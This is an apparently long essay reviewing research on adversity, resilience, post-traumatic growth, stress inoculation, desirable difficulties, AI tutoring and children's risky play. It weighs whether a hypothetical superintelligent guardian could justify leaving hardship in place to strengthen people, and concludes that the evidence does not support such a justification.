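Psychologists have often found that people who have experienced more adversity have worse mental health. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Us*, Seery, Holman and Silver (2010) asked whether people who had experienced none were the best off. They asked 2,398 American adults from a nationally representative panel how many times, up to four, they had experienced each of 37 kinds of bad event, such as assault, divorce, serious illness and the death of a parent. Over the next two years, the researchers measured participants' distress, satisfaction with life, symptoms of post-traumatic stress after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and how far poor health interfered with their work and social lives.

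On average, people with more adversity did worse on all four measures. But people who reported two to four events tended to do best, ahead of both those who reported five or more and the 194 who reported none. People with a moderate amount of past adversity also coped best with new adversity. Among people with no past adversity, one standard deviation of new adversity was associated with a rise in distress of 0.27 standard deviations. The rise was 0.12 among people with a lot of past adversity and close to zero among those in between.

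The advantage of some adversity over none was small. The researchers fitted a curve of the form *bx* + *cx*², where *x* is lifetime adversity in standard deviations, on a scale that compresses high counts. For distress, they estimated *b* at −0.227 and *c* at 0.101. The curve's lowest point is therefore *b*²/4*c*, or 0.13 standard deviations, below its starting point. That difference would move someone from the middle of the population to being less distressed than about 55 per cent of it. The same calculation for life satisfaction gives 0.29 standard deviations, or about the 61st percentile. When the researchers repeated the analysis without compressing the scores, the advantage in distress was too small to distinguish from chance, but the other three advantages remained.

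The typical participant had experienced more adversity than the amount linked to the best outcomes. The median was seven events, and 69 per cent of people reported at least five. So even if the curve shows exactly how adversity affects people, most of them would have been better off with less of it.

Much of this adversity also happened mainly to someone else. Bereavements made up 39.5 per cent of all the events, and a loved one's illness or injury another 15 per cent. A guardian could hardly ensure that everyone had the ideal two to four events without letting some people's relatives fall ill or die, and under the victim-centred constraint, the survivors' resilience cannot justify those deaths.

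### Why the curve may mislead

Seery and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot establish causation, because they compared people with different histories and did not follow the same people from before their first misfortune. People with different histories may differ in other ways too. Only people who marry can get divorced, and someone with many friends will go to more funerals, so people who have never suffered a loss might have been lonelier to begin with.

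The researchers checked whether people with no adversity differed in other ways. They were no more likely than those with a few events to live alone, to have never married or to be out of work. But they were poorer, less conscientious and less emotionally stable than people with two to four events. The curve remained when the researchers adjusted for income and personality, which makes these explanations less likely, though the adjustment couldn't account for differences they hadn't measured.

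Another difficulty is that people may have forgotten some misfortunes or preferred not to mention them. Those who reported no adversity were 44 years old on average, and none of them reported a bereavement, a loved one's serious illness or serious money trouble, although some people are that lucky. Seery and colleagues reply that they would expect unhappy people to report more misfortunes, and that this tendency cannot explain why people who reported none did worse than people who reported a few.

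Concealment could explain the gap in distress, though. On the fitted curve, people with a lot of adversity are about half a standard deviation more distressed than people at the point where distress is lowest. If a quarter of those who reported no adversity had been through that much, they would raise their group's average distress by about 0.13 standard deviations, which is the whole gap. But the gap in life satisfaction would be hard to explain this way even if everyone in the group had been hiding adversity.

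Survivorship bias affects the other end of the curve. People who had died of an illness, an overdose or suicide could not join the panel, and people in prison or living on the street were unlikely to, because the company recruited by telephoning households. The participants with the most adversity were therefore people who had come through it well enough to answer a survey, so the real damage is probably worse than the curve suggests. Memoirs make hardship look less harmful for the same reason, since people whom poverty destroyed seldom write them.

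### Later studies

Seery and colleagues found the same pattern in two laboratory studies, reported in *An Upside to Adversity?*. People with a moderate number of past misfortunes reacted less badly to pain, and their bodies responded better while they took a test. This is useful support because it doesn't rely on people's memories of how they coped, though it still relies on their memories of what had happened to them.

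Researchers disagree about whether past adversity makes new misfortunes easier to bear. In *Steeling or Sensitizing?*, Kok, Twisk and colleagues (2021) followed 2,069 Dutch adults, aged 55 to 84 at the start, for up to 16 years. The more misfortunes people had already had, the less a new one added to their symptoms of depression. The researchers did not find that a moderate number of past misfortunes protected people best. People with more past misfortunes also tended to be more depressed overall, so a man who had lost two brothers might react less to another death than a man who had lost none, and still be more depressed.

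*Lifetime Adversity in the Context of Monthly Adversity and Psychological Well-Being* (2022) reports that people with more past adversity showed larger increases in depression and anxiety in months when something bad happened. The study surveyed 358 people aged 50 to 65 every month for two years.

The disagreement may come partly from differences in what researchers count as adversity. In *Further exploring the impact of cumulative lifetime adversity on life satisfaction*, Bossert, Jayawickreme and colleagues (2024) found in a sample of 1,009 adults that the results depended on the type of adversity and how they measured it. Seery and colleagues mention earlier work with the same implication. People who have lived through a flood or an earthquake may cope better with the next one, and a second divorce reduces life satisfaction less than a first, but each further spell of unemployment hurts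 more. If the effect depends on the type of misfortune, no single number of misfortunes can be the right one.

The largest summary so far is *The curvilinear relationship between stress and mental health*, by Chen, Ma and Gan (2026). They combined 23 studies, with 31,422 participants, that had looked for a curve in the relationship between stress and mental health. The straight-line correlation was −0.173, and the extra correlation due to the curve was −0.053. When squared, these figures mean that the straight line accounts for about 3 per cent of the differences in people's mental health, and the curve for about 0.3 per cent more.

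Even that small curve need not mean that some stress is better than none, because the same statistical result appears if each further adversity does more harm than the one before. For this reason, Seery and colleagues also checked that people's results improved as adversity rose from zero. Arbel and colleagues found a different reason for caution, according to *Strength-based steeling effects in cascades of parenting adversity*. Teenagers in their study were least distressed when their parents were under moderate stress, but the pattern did not reappear when the researchers used earlier stress to predict later distress.

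The evidence linking a lot of adversity to poor mental health is much stronger than the evidence that a little adversity is better than none.

### Do people really grow after trauma?

In the 1990s, the psychologists Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun proposed the idea of post-traumatic growth. *The Relationship Between Cognitive Behavioral Therapy and Post-Traumatic Growth* describes this as ending up better than before as a result of struggling with a trauma, whereas resilience only requires a return to normal. Tedeschi and Calhoun measure growth with a 21-statement questionnaire, in which people rate how far a crisis has changed them, for example in their relationships, personal strength and appreciation of life. Many people report such changes. A review cited in *Psychometric properties of the Post-Traumatic Growth Inventory-Short Form (PTGI-SF) in Chilean population* puts the proportion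 who grow at 55 to 83 per cent of those exposed to trauma.

But the questionnaire is very difficult to answer accurately. A woman who has survived a car crash has to remember what she was like before it, judge what she is like now, and decide how much of the difference is due to the crash. She may think she has grown because she remembers her old self as shallower than she was, or because it is comforting to believe that something so awful did some good.

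In "Does Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth Reflect Genuine Positive Change?" (2009), Patricia Frazier and colleagues tested whether people who report growing after trauma have actually changed. They gave students questionnaires about the areas in which people say they grow, and repeated them about two months later. In the meantime, 122 of the students had been through something traumatic. How much these students' scores had changed was mostly unrelated to how much they thought they had changed. Students who reported more growth had tended to become more distressed, while those whose scores had improved had become less distressed.

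After two months, these students were already reporting growth that their own answers did not show. Two months is not long, and real changes could still come later.

Later work also suggests that reported growth can be a way of coping with distress. *Understanding Posttraumatic Growth Following Lifetime Trauma* describes an "illusory growth" group, whose distress stayed the same or rose over four months. But distress does not prove that growth is false, since a grieving man may be miserable and still have become kinder. *Growing through adversity* (2025), a meta-analysis of studies of young people, concludes that growth and stress symptoms can coexist, although very severe symptoms may hinder growth.

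Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann (2019) combined studies that had followed people through major events, both good and bad. On average, people's self-esteem, relationships and sense of control improved after both kinds. In studies that also followed people who did not go through the event, those people had usually changed about as much. Much apparent growth through suffering may therefore be change that happens anyway as people get older. And if good events are followed by as much growth as bad ones, people may not need to suffer to mature. Mangelsdorf and colleagues wanted more high-quality studies before drawing a final conclusion. In "Fixing the Growth Illusion" (2019), Frank Infurna and Eranda Jayawickreme likewise called for research that measures people before misfortune and keeps measuring them afterwards.

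### Does suffering make people kinder?

Seery and colleagues did not measure how people treat others. The research most relevant to Hick is on what Ervin Staub and Johanna Vollhardt call altruism born of suffering, where people respond to their own suffering by helping others. *Epidemiology of compassion*, a literature review, covers 13 tests of the link between past adversity and compassion. Nine found that people who had suffered more were more compassionate. Vollhardt and Staub found, for instance, that people who had been through a disaster or violence were more willing to help members of other groups who were suffering in a similar way.

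People often feel less compassion for a crowd of victims than for one. Daniel Lim and David DeSteno found this pattern in participants who had suffered little, but those who had suffered more felt more compassion as the number of victims rose. Lim and DeSteno think this is because the participants who had suffered more were more confident that they could help.

These findings fit Hick's theory well, but they do not show that suffering made anyone compassionate. Compassionate people may get more involved in other people's troubles, and so have more troubles to report. Psychologists who measured people before and after adversity have tended to find no change, or a decline, in compassion, gratitude, self-control and wisdom.

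Having suffered can also make people harsher. In "Having 'Been There' Doesn't Mean I Care" (2015), Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loran Nordgren found that people who had been bullied were less sympathetic than others towards a bullied teenager who failed to cope and lashed out. Apparently they remembered getting through the bullying but forgot how hard it had been. Hick expects hardship to teach people sympathy for those who struggle, but people who have overcome a hardship may instead become less sympathetic to those who can't.

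*Childhood adversity and later life prosocial behavior* reports interviews with older Irish people who had suffered as children. Helping others gave them a sense of purpose and helped them make sense of what had happened. But those who had suffered within their own families also described being exhausted by helping, sometimes so much that they wanted to do less of it. Their kindness was real, though it seems to have been partly a way of coping with the harm they had suffered.

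Researchers have studied honesty and courage much less than compassion. They know more about neuroticism, a tendency to worry and low moods. In two large samples of American adults, those who reported more adversity early in life were more neurotic on average. Neuroticism isn't a vice, but these results offer little support for the idea that early hardship produces calm, steady adults.

### What this means for Hick

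Hick claims only that hardship is an opportunity to grow, so he can accept almost all of this evidence. If hardship made two people in ten much kinder and the other eight a little more bitter, the average change might be negative even though two people had grown.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and calls it an accurate empirical observation that many people tend to improve in character through periods of suffering. That may be true, but much of the apparent evidence is self-reports, the kind of evidence that Frazier and her colleagues found unreliable. It is safer to say that some people improve, and that nobody knows how many or how much of the improvement the suffering caused.

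Hick's theodicy also requires that people who did not grow through suffering had a real opportunity to do so. Whether hardship damages people seems to depend heavily on its kind and on how much they have already been through, and few people choose either. Some harm also appears only later. William Copeland and colleagues followed children into adulthood and found that those who had seemed unharmed by adversity were still more likely to develop emotional disorders than children who had not faced it, and tended to have worse health and less money. It is therefore often hard to tell whether people who respond badly to hardship wasted an opportunity or never had one. Hick could at least expect them to have another chance after death.

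A guardian that left hardship in place to improve people would need stronger evidence than Hick does. A doctor who gave a drug that harmed most patients could not defend it by saying that each of them had an opportunity to get better. A guardian could not determine from counts of past misfortunes whom a particular hardship would help.

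## Can hardship be dosed so that it strengthens people?

Ordinary misfortune is a poor guide to dosage, because nobody decides who will be bereaved or how badly. Experiments come closest to testing calibrated adversity, because experimenters can assign people to a hardship at random, keep it mild and stop it on time. But the hardships are usually small, and experimenters have mostly measured calmness and skill rather than moral character.

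### Practising under stress

The psychologist Donald Meichenbaum developed stress inoculation training in the early 1970s as a treatment for phobias. The name is an analogy with vaccination, since people face manageable stress so that they can cope better with greater stress later. PHCoE's *Stress Inoculation Training for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2021), a US military health brief, describes three phases. First, the trainer explains how stress works and helps the patient work out what they find stressful. Then the patient learns ways of coping, such as relaxation, problem-solving and encouraging self-talk. The patient uses these skills only in the last phase, in conditions that become more and more like the real thing. Someone terrified of public speaking might imagine giving a talk, then give it to the trainer, then to a small group. Much of the programme is therefore teaching, and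 patients learn how to cope with the hardship before they face it.

Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996), in *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance*, combined 37 studies with 1,837 participants. They found that the training correlated with less anxiety about a specific task, such as an exam or a speech (0.509), less anxiety in general at the time (0.373), and better performance (0.296). If the trained and untrained groups were the same size, the last figure means that the average trained person performed better than about 73 per cent of untrained people. That is a substantial benefit, though the training reduced anxiety more than it improved performance.

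Some of the benefit may come from the attention people get. The effect on task anxiety was 0.588 when the untrained group had no contact with the researchers, but 0.380 when that group spent as much time on some other activity. Rehearsing in imagination reduced task anxiety more than acting the situation out, but acting it out improved performance more (0.476 against 0.157). Extra sessions reduced anxiety further but made no difference to performance.

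Sports coaches and police instructors use a simpler method, in which people practise a skill while something is at stake. A player who misses might have to clean the changing room, or an officer at target practice might face someone who fires back. Low, Sandercock and colleagues (2020), in *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, combined 14 such studies with 394 participants. After they removed one extreme result, the average person who had trained under pressure did better when tested under pressure than about 75 per cent of those who had trained without pressure. Only one of the 14 studies checked whether the benefit lasted.

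In one experiment, darts players who practised throwing under pressure kept up their performance in a later pressured test, whereas those who had experienced the pressure without practising got worse. This counts against the view that hardship strengthens people by itself. The players seem to have needed practice at throwing well while anxious. If so, a guardian could not make a sailor better at handling storms just by frightening him.

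### Monkeys that spent an hour away from home

For ethical reasons, researchers don't randomly assign young children to suffer, so the best-controlled experiments on early stress are on animals. Karen Parker, David Lyons and colleagues at Stanford University studied squirrel monkeys, which live in groups and stay close to their mothers when young. In *Prospective investigation of stress inoculation in young monkeys* (2004), they randomly chose 11 young monkeys for stress and left nine undisturbed. Once a week for ten weeks, starting when the monkeys were 17 weeks old, they separated each of the 11 from its mother and group for an hour.

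The monkey spent the hour in a cage with toys, where it could see, hear and smell unfamiliar monkeys but not touch them. It called in distress and its cortisol, a stress hormone, rose, but both soon returned to normal after it went home. Lyons and Parker (2007), in *Stress Inoculation-Induced Indications of Resilience in Monkeys*, explain that the week between sessions gave it ample time to recover.

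Two months after the last session, the researchers put every monkey in an unfamiliar cage with its mother for half an hour a day. The monkeys inoculated by earlier separations clung to their mothers less, explored and ate more, and had lower levels of stress hormones. At 18 months, the monkeys had to resist reaching straight for food in a clear box and reach round the side instead. All the inoculated monkeys eventually managed this on every trial, but fewer than half of the others did. At two and a half years, the inoculated monkeys were also quicker to investigate new objects, even in a test that caused them no stress.

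In rats, short separations seem to work because the mother licks and grooms her pups more when they come back. Lyons and Parker tested this by removing some young monkeys together with their mothers. These monkeys later received less maternal care than the others, but they too had smaller hormone responses to a strange cage. So in squirrel monkeys, the experience itself seems to matter more than extra mothering afterwards.

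Parker, Buckmaster and colleagues (2019), in *Nonlinear relationship between early life stress exposure and subsequent resilience in monkeys*, then looked at dosage by comparing 62 monkeys that had experienced from zero to three kinds of stress: leaving the group, leaving the mother and having an injection beforehand. Monkeys that had experienced one or two kinds were later less anxious than those that had experienced none, but those that had experienced all three were mostly no different from the monkeys with none.

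This looks like the pattern that Seery and colleagues found in people's histories of misfortune, but here the researchers controlled the stress. The evidence for the downturn is thin, though. Ten of the 21 monkeys with three stressors had an injection of an anti-anxiety drug, so it is odd to count them among the most stressed. The other 11 had a dummy injection, and the researchers studied them at a different time from the monkeys with one or two stressors. The third stressor mostly cancelled the benefit, and did not leave the monkeys worse off than if they had never left home.

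There are several reasons to be cautious about applying this to people. The review *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)* notes that one team did all the squirrel monkey studies and used some of the animals more than once. Laboratory life is also very regular, so a weekly hour somewhere else may have given the monkeys some variety that most children already have. Species also differ, as the rats show. Finally, the monkeys became calmer, more curious and more self-controlled, which would help a person be brave or patient, but nobody tested whether they treated other monkeys better.

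### Difficulties that help people learn

Teachers can use a milder form of hardship. In 1994, the psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulty" for a condition that slows people down as they learn but helps them remember or use the material later. He and the psychologist Elizabeth Bjork have argued ever since that students and teachers confuse how well someone is doing now with how much they have learned.

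Testing oneself is a good example of a difficulty that helps people learn. In 2006, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had some students read a passage four times, and others read it once and then try three times to write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the first group remembered 83 per cent of the passage and the second group 71 per cent. A week later, the first group remembered only 40 per cent, while the second remembered 61 per cent.

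Mixing different kinds of problem, which psychologists call interleaving, can have an even larger effect. Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor taught students to calculate the volumes of four unusual solids. Students who practised one kind at a time got 89 per cent of the practice problems right, while those who practised all four mixed together got 60 per cent. On a test a week later, the first group scored 20 per cent and the mixed group scored 63 per cent. The mixed group had practised choosing the formula as well as using it.

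Spacing out study sessions also helps, and the best gap depends on how long the person wants to remember the material. In an experiment with more than 1,300 people, Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues found that a gap of about a day was best for a test a week later, and a gap of about three weeks was best for a test almost a year later. A teacher therefore can't choose the right amount of difficulty without knowing how long students need to remember the material.

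The Bjorks explain these effects by distinguishing how well someone has learned a fact from how easily they can currently recall it. Recalling a fact strengthens learning most when the fact has become hard to recall. For example, recalling a telephone number the next day takes more effort than repeating it right after reading it, and strengthens learning more. But if the person has completely forgotten the number, trying to recall it achieves little unless they then see the right answer.

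A difficulty is desirable only if it makes learners do the kind of thinking that helps them, and only if they know enough to succeed at it. In 2018, a team in Melbourne released Sans Forgetica, a typeface with gaps in its letters, hoping that readers would remember more if they had to work harder. Later experiments found that it was harder to read but did not improve memory.

The students in Roediger and Karpicke's study gained from the effort of remembering without having to be miserable, which helps separate the useful part of hardship from the unpleasant part. A guardian that wanted people to know more could make them work for their knowledge without making them suffer much.

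### Antifragility

In *Antifragile* (2012), the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb calls a thing fragile if variability harms it, robust if it is unaffected, and antifragile if it benefits. A wine glass is fragile and a rock is robust. Muscles are antifragile, within limits, because they grow stronger after occasional heavy loads.

To put Taleb's idea mathematically, let *f*(*x*) be how much someone gains from an amount of stress *x*. If the curve bends upwards (is convex), two unequal doses do more good than two equal ones with the same total. For example, if *f*(*x*) = *x*², two doses of 5 give 25 + 25 = 50, while one dose of 10 and one of 0 give 100. Similarly, Taleb says that lifting a hundred pounds once does more good than lifting one pound a hundred times.

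He connects this with hormesis, in which a small amount of something does good although a large amount does harm. But hormesis is about the average dose, while antifragility is about how much the dose varies. A hormetic response eventually declines as the dose rises, so its curve bends downward around the peak, whereas an antifragile response bends upward. For example, if the benefit of a dose *x* is *f*(*x*) = 4*x* − *x*², the best dose is 2. Two doses of 2 give a total benefit of 8, while a dose of 4 and a dose of 0 give none. In this example, variation around the best dose reduces the average benefit by exactly the variance of the dose.

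So evidence that a moderate amount of stress is best does not show that people are antifragile. If anything, it suggests that someone already getting the right amount should get it steadily. The squirrel monkeys had their stress in short bursts with long rests, which fits Taleb's picture. But Parker and colleagues did not test whether the bursts were better, which would have meant comparing the ten one-hour separations with the same ten hours spread over the ten weeks, at under nine minutes a day.

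The idea is harder to apply to whole people, because the same ordeal might make someone better at bearing pain and worse at trusting others. People can also die or break down, after which they gain nothing from later variation. Taleb recognises that a system is often antifragile because its parts are fragile. When restaurants go bankrupt, the surviving ones learn from their failures. Investigating a plane crash makes later flights safer but doesn't help the passengers who were on that plane. A guardian that let people fail in order to strengthen humanity would violate the victim-centred constraint unless those people gained something too.

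### AI tutors that hold back

AI systems already regulate how much difficulty people face, if only by how much help they give. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024; journal version 2025) describes a study in which high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with no AI, with a GPT-4 chatbot that would simply give them answers, or with a version that gave hints instead. All of them then took an exam without AI.

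According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students given a plain chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower on the exam. They had relied too heavily on the chatbot. Students given a version that offered hints solved 127 per cent more practice problems, but did about as well on the exam as students without AI.

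The hints therefore prevented most of the harm, but students who had 127 per cent more success in practice did not get better exam results. These findings are evidence that a helper can weaken people by removing too much difficulty, but not that adding difficulty makes people stronger than they would otherwise have been.

Newer studies suggest the same. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, in which AI help improved people's work on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. When they then had to work without it, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had not had help. Liu suggests that AI teaches people to expect immediate answers. Some may also have been annoyed at losing a useful tool, in which case their persistence might recover. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper,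 *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, and quotes the researcher Rismanchian's worry that students are surrendering their thinking to AI in writing and science as well as mathematics.

Help does not always weaken people. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and new agents improved fastest. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for a while worked faster than they had before they had it. They had apparently learned from its suggestions, perhaps because they still had to choose a reply and could see at once whether it satisfied the customer.

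AI can also support people's own efforts. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of disadvantaged students, reports that an AI mentor helped them manage their own learning when its designers had it ask about strategy and barred it from giving answers.

### What a good dose depends on

The right dose of hardship has to be one the person can manage, and what people can manage varies. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which students used AI to find faults in a program. Students who already understood the problem asked precise questions and did well, while those who did not asked vague questions and followed the AI's unproductive suggestions. A tutor that gave both groups the same hint would probably help the first and confuse the second.

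Chen and Ma (2026) tried to quantify difficulty in *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*. Their system trains emergency call-takers in Nashville by playing a caller, who may be panicking, confused or barely able to speak English. They calculate a call's complexity as *N*/15.6 + *D* + *C*, where *N* is the number of steps the trainee must take, *D* is the number of departments to involve, and *C* is the number of difficult features the caller has. Trainees' scores fell by 6.7 percentage points for each unit of complexity. Chen and Ma recommend calls with a complexity between 1.34 and 1.57, where trainees struggle but can still succeed.

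That range is more precise than the evidence supports. At 6.7 points per unit, the expected scores at its two ends differ by only about 1.5 points. Chen and Ma also based the range on how trainees performed during the exercise, which the Bjorks would call a poor guide to learning. Chen and Ma have not yet measured whether trainees handle real emergencies better.

Their most useful finding concerns feedback. At first, the system listed everything a trainee had missed, which could be a long list after a hard call. When the researchers had it also mention what the trainee had done right, the proportion who finished difficult sessions rose from 76 to 89 per cent, although the calls were just as hard. The researchers did not run a randomised comparison, so something else may have changed too, but the result suggests that what happens after a hardship can matter as much as the hardship itself.

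Recovery matters in a similar way. *Seeding Stress Resilience through Inoculation* (Ashokan, Sivasubramanian and Mitra, 2016), a review of animal research, reports that rat pups separated from their mothers for short periods became better at regulating stress, while pups separated for three hours a day for two weeks became oversensitive to it.

The same review finds that control makes a great difference. Animals tend to become fearful and passive, a condition called learned helplessness, when they receive shocks they cannot avoid, but not when they can do something to stop the shocks. The squirrel monkeys, however, benefited from separations they could not end. Control may matter less when stress is brief and mild, but it would be reckless to assume that it matters less when stress is severe.

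People who are given control may use it to avoid the difficulties they most need. In one experiment with 199 people, software that made them think before accepting an AI's advice reduced their over-reliance on it, compared with software that simply explained the advice, but they liked it less. In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) gave six designers an AI that deliberately hid words, answered slowly or spoke in metaphors. One designer found this liberating. Another, who had been copying the AI's ideas word for word, called it "just annoying" and wanted the answers. Six people is a very small sample, but most teachers will recognise both reactions. Kocaballi and colleagues conclude that people should be able to switch such obstacles off, but acknowledge that this may defeat the purpose.

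Even with the right dose, people may not carry what they learn into the rest of their lives. In *Stress inoculation in mice induces global resilience*, Ayash, Schmitt and colleagues (2020) found that training mice in one kind of stress can help them with others. In people, programmes that try to build general resilience have had small effects. In *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025) report the results of a meta-analysis of 37 studies of workplace programmes. Soon after the training, the average participant was more resilient than about 60 per cent of people who had not had it. At later follow-ups the figure was about 53 per cent, barely better than no training. School programmes had a similarly small effect, and the reviewers who combined those trials had very low confidence in the result.

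The largest gains were in the tasks people had practised, such as throwing darts, giving speeches or calculating volumes. Those gains are worth having, and a guardian would know roughly how to help people get good at something difficult. But Hick's virtues are much more general than these skills. A police officer who has trained under fire may shoot more accurately the next time someone fires at her, but none of these studies measured whether she would be quicker to admit a mistake or kinder to the person she arrests.

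## Does shielding children from risk weaken them?

Hick compared God to a parent, and parents are also the closest familiar comparison for a superintelligent guardian. Many psychologists and paediatricians now think that parents in rich countries protect their children too much, and that this makes the children grow up more anxious and less capable. If they are right, a guardian that prevented nearly all harm might have the same effect on everyone.

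### Play that can hurt

Ellen Sandseter, a Norwegian researcher who watched young children play and asked them about it, defines risky play as thrilling play that involves uncertainty and some chance of injury. She found six kinds, which involve great heights, high speed, dangerous tools, nearby dangers such as fire and water, play-fighting, and exploring places where a child could get lost. Researchers later added crashing into things for fun and watching other children do something frightening. Whether play is risky depends a lot on how daring it feels to the child, so a toddler jumping off a chair and a ten-year-old high in a tree can both be engaged in risky play.

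People who favour risky play still want to protect children from some dangers. They distinguish a risk, which a child can recognise and decide how to handle, from a hazard, which a child cannot see or cannot manage. *Healthy childhood development through outdoor risky play* (Beaulieu and Beno, 2024), a position statement for the Canadian Paediatric Society, gives the example of climbing, where how high to go is a risk and a rotten branch is a hazard.

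Risky play might help children by reducing fear. Sandseter and the psychologist Leif Kennair suggested in 2011 that young children naturally fear things they cannot yet cope with, such as heights and deep water. They get used to these things through risky play as they become able to handle them, whereas children who never play this way may stay afraid. Therapists treat phobias in a similar way, by helping patients approach what they fear in small steps. Risky play might also teach judgement. A child who tests a branch before putting her weight on it learns about branches and about her own limits.

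The theory about fear has some support from a long-running study of people born in Dunedin, New Zealand. Richie Poulton and colleagues (1998) found that those who had hurt themselves badly in falls between the ages of five and nine were less likely to fear heights at 18. But children who are already fearless may climb more, and so fall more, and still be fearless at 18.

### What happens when children take more risks

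Brussoni, Gibbons and colleagues (2015), in *What is the Relationship between Risky Outdoor Play and Health in Children?*, reviewed 18 studies with about 50,000 participants and concluded that risky outdoor play does more good than harm. For example, children whose parents let them roam were usually more active, and in one study they met their friends more often. But the reviewers rated the evidence as very low to moderate in quality and found only one randomised trial, in which researchers put tyres, milk crates and other loose materials in school playgrounds. Children at those schools got 1.8 minutes more moderate or vigorous exercise during breaks than children at other schools, but no more over the whole day.

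Serious injuries seem to be rare. Brussoni and colleagues cite a rate of 0.15 to 0.17 medically treated injuries per 1,000 hours of unstructured physical activity, which is lower than the rate for sport or for walking and cycling to places. At that rate, a child who played for two hours every day would need treatment about once every eight or nine years. But the figure covers ordinary active play as well as the riskiest kinds, so it may be too low for a child who spends those hours climbing trees.

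One of the 18 studies followed 25,782 New Zealand schoolchildren for a year. They had 57 playground fractures, none to the head or spine, and 58 per cent came from falls of 1.5 metres or less. The researchers concluded that the height of the equipment made no difference. But if children spend most of their time on low equipment, most fractures will happen there even if high equipment is more dangerous. Beaulieu and Beno mention another review, which found that falls from above 1.5 metres were more likely to break a bone.

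A later trial in New Zealand is a better test of what happens when adults relax the rules. Researchers randomly chose eight of 16 primary schools to make their playgrounds more challenging. According to the University of Otago (2017), these schools added loose materials for building, and the researchers encouraged them to allow tree climbing, play-fighting and going outside on rainy days. Staff thought the children had become more active, but Farmer, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of increasing risk and challenge in the school playground*, used motion sensors and found no increase in activity. The children's weight had not changed either.

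After two years, children at the riskier playgrounds had 64 per cent higher odds of saying they were happy at school. They also had 33 per cent higher odds of reporting pushing and shoving, but 31 per cent lower odds of telling a teacher about bullying. Rachael Taylor, one of the researchers, said they could not tell whether the children had got better at settling disputes or had become more resilient. The children may instead have told teachers less often because they expected less help at a school with fewer rules. Teachers at these schools noticed slightly more bullying. By then, a quarter of the 840 children had left the study.

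The most recent review, *Outdoor risky play and health-related outcomes in children aged 3–12 years* (Ramsden, Jerebine and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. It covers 74 studies, and again the results were mostly favourable. But the measured effects were consistently small, and most of the quantitative studies compared children at a single point in time. Brussoni and Sandseter helped write both reviews, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

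Ramsden and colleagues found very little direct evidence that risky play improves judgement. In one experiment with 76 children aged four to six, those who had spent weeks doing risky play at school got better at spotting risks in a computer test, but no better at handling them in the playground. The only study that measured injuries numerically surveyed 862 young children. Those who tried more kinds of risky play got hurt more, although this was hardly true of children with good self-control.

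Parents and teachers were much more positive in interviews. They said children became more confident and got up after a fall instead of crying. A researcher in Norway watched a four-year-old struggle two metres up a thin tree and tell himself, "I really did dare that!" This looks like courage on a small scale. Nobody has followed such children long enough to find out whether they become braver adults, and teachers who have just introduced risky play may be inclined to see it working.

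The Canadian Paediatric Society nevertheless recommends risky play, and wants children to be "as safe as necessary" rather than "as safe as possible". Beaulieu and Beno advise doctors to suggest it as one way to prevent or manage obesity, anxiety and behavioural problems. The evidence for this is thin, particularly for obesity, since the New Zealand trial found no effect on weight. Beaulieu and Beno also point out that tree climbing accounts for 195 of every 100,000 injuries in a Canadian hospital database, while soccer accounts for 4,296, but that difference mainly shows that more children play soccer. Still, the advice is sensible if children enjoy climbing trees and rarely come to serious harm, even if climbing makes them no healthier.

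### Safetyism and the loss of independence

In *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018), the lawyer Greg Lukianoff and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argue more broadly that children are antifragile, in Taleb's sense, and that treating them as fragile makes them so. They use "safetyism" to describe a culture that treats safety as sacred, so that people refuse to trade any of it for other things they value. They think such a culture has also stretched "safety" to include protection from upsetting ideas. They blame overprotective parents and the decline of free play, among other causes, for the anxiety of students who started arriving at American universities around 2013.

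Gray, Lancy and Bjorklund (2023) argue in *Decline in Independent Activity* that playing, roaming and helping out without adults makes children happy at the time and prepares them to deal with stress later. Children have lost a lot of this freedom. In England, 86 per cent of children aged seven to eleven could travel to school without an adult in 1971, but 35 per cent could in 1990 and 25 per cent in 2010. David Bjorklund blames "good intentions carried too far" in Florida Atlantic University's *All Work, No Independent Play Cause of Youth Declining Mental Health*. He and his co-authors conclude that the loss of independence is possibly a major cause of worse mental health, though not the only one.

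But many things have changed since 1971, and the dates don't match very well. English children lost most of their freedom to travel alone before 1990, whereas rates of depression among teenagers in several countries rose sharply only in the 2010s. In the United States, the suicide rate among older teenagers fell by about a third between 1990 and the mid-2000s, and there is no sign that parents were giving them more independence then. Gray and colleagues reply that mental health has been getting worse for decades, not just the past 10 or 15 years. There could also be a delay, since people who had little freedom at eight might not become depressed until 18, but almost any two trends will fit if the delay can be of any length.

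The decline in young people's mental health has other possible explanations. Haidt has since put much of the blame on smartphones and social media, though the psychologist Candice Odgers has argued that the evidence against social media is also mostly correlational. Pressure at school may have increased, and young people may have become more willing to tell a doctor or researcher that they are depressed. Independence may still matter, but these other possible causes make it impossible to say how much of the decline is due to overprotection.

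Many children, however, already face too much danger or adversity, including those who live with violence or neglect. Beaulieu and Beno describe mothers new to Canada who kept their children indoors because of discarded needles and drug users in the local parks. Safer parks would help those children, but less worried mothers would not. Indigenous children in Canada are disproportionately at risk of injury, and nobody has studied how risky play affects them.

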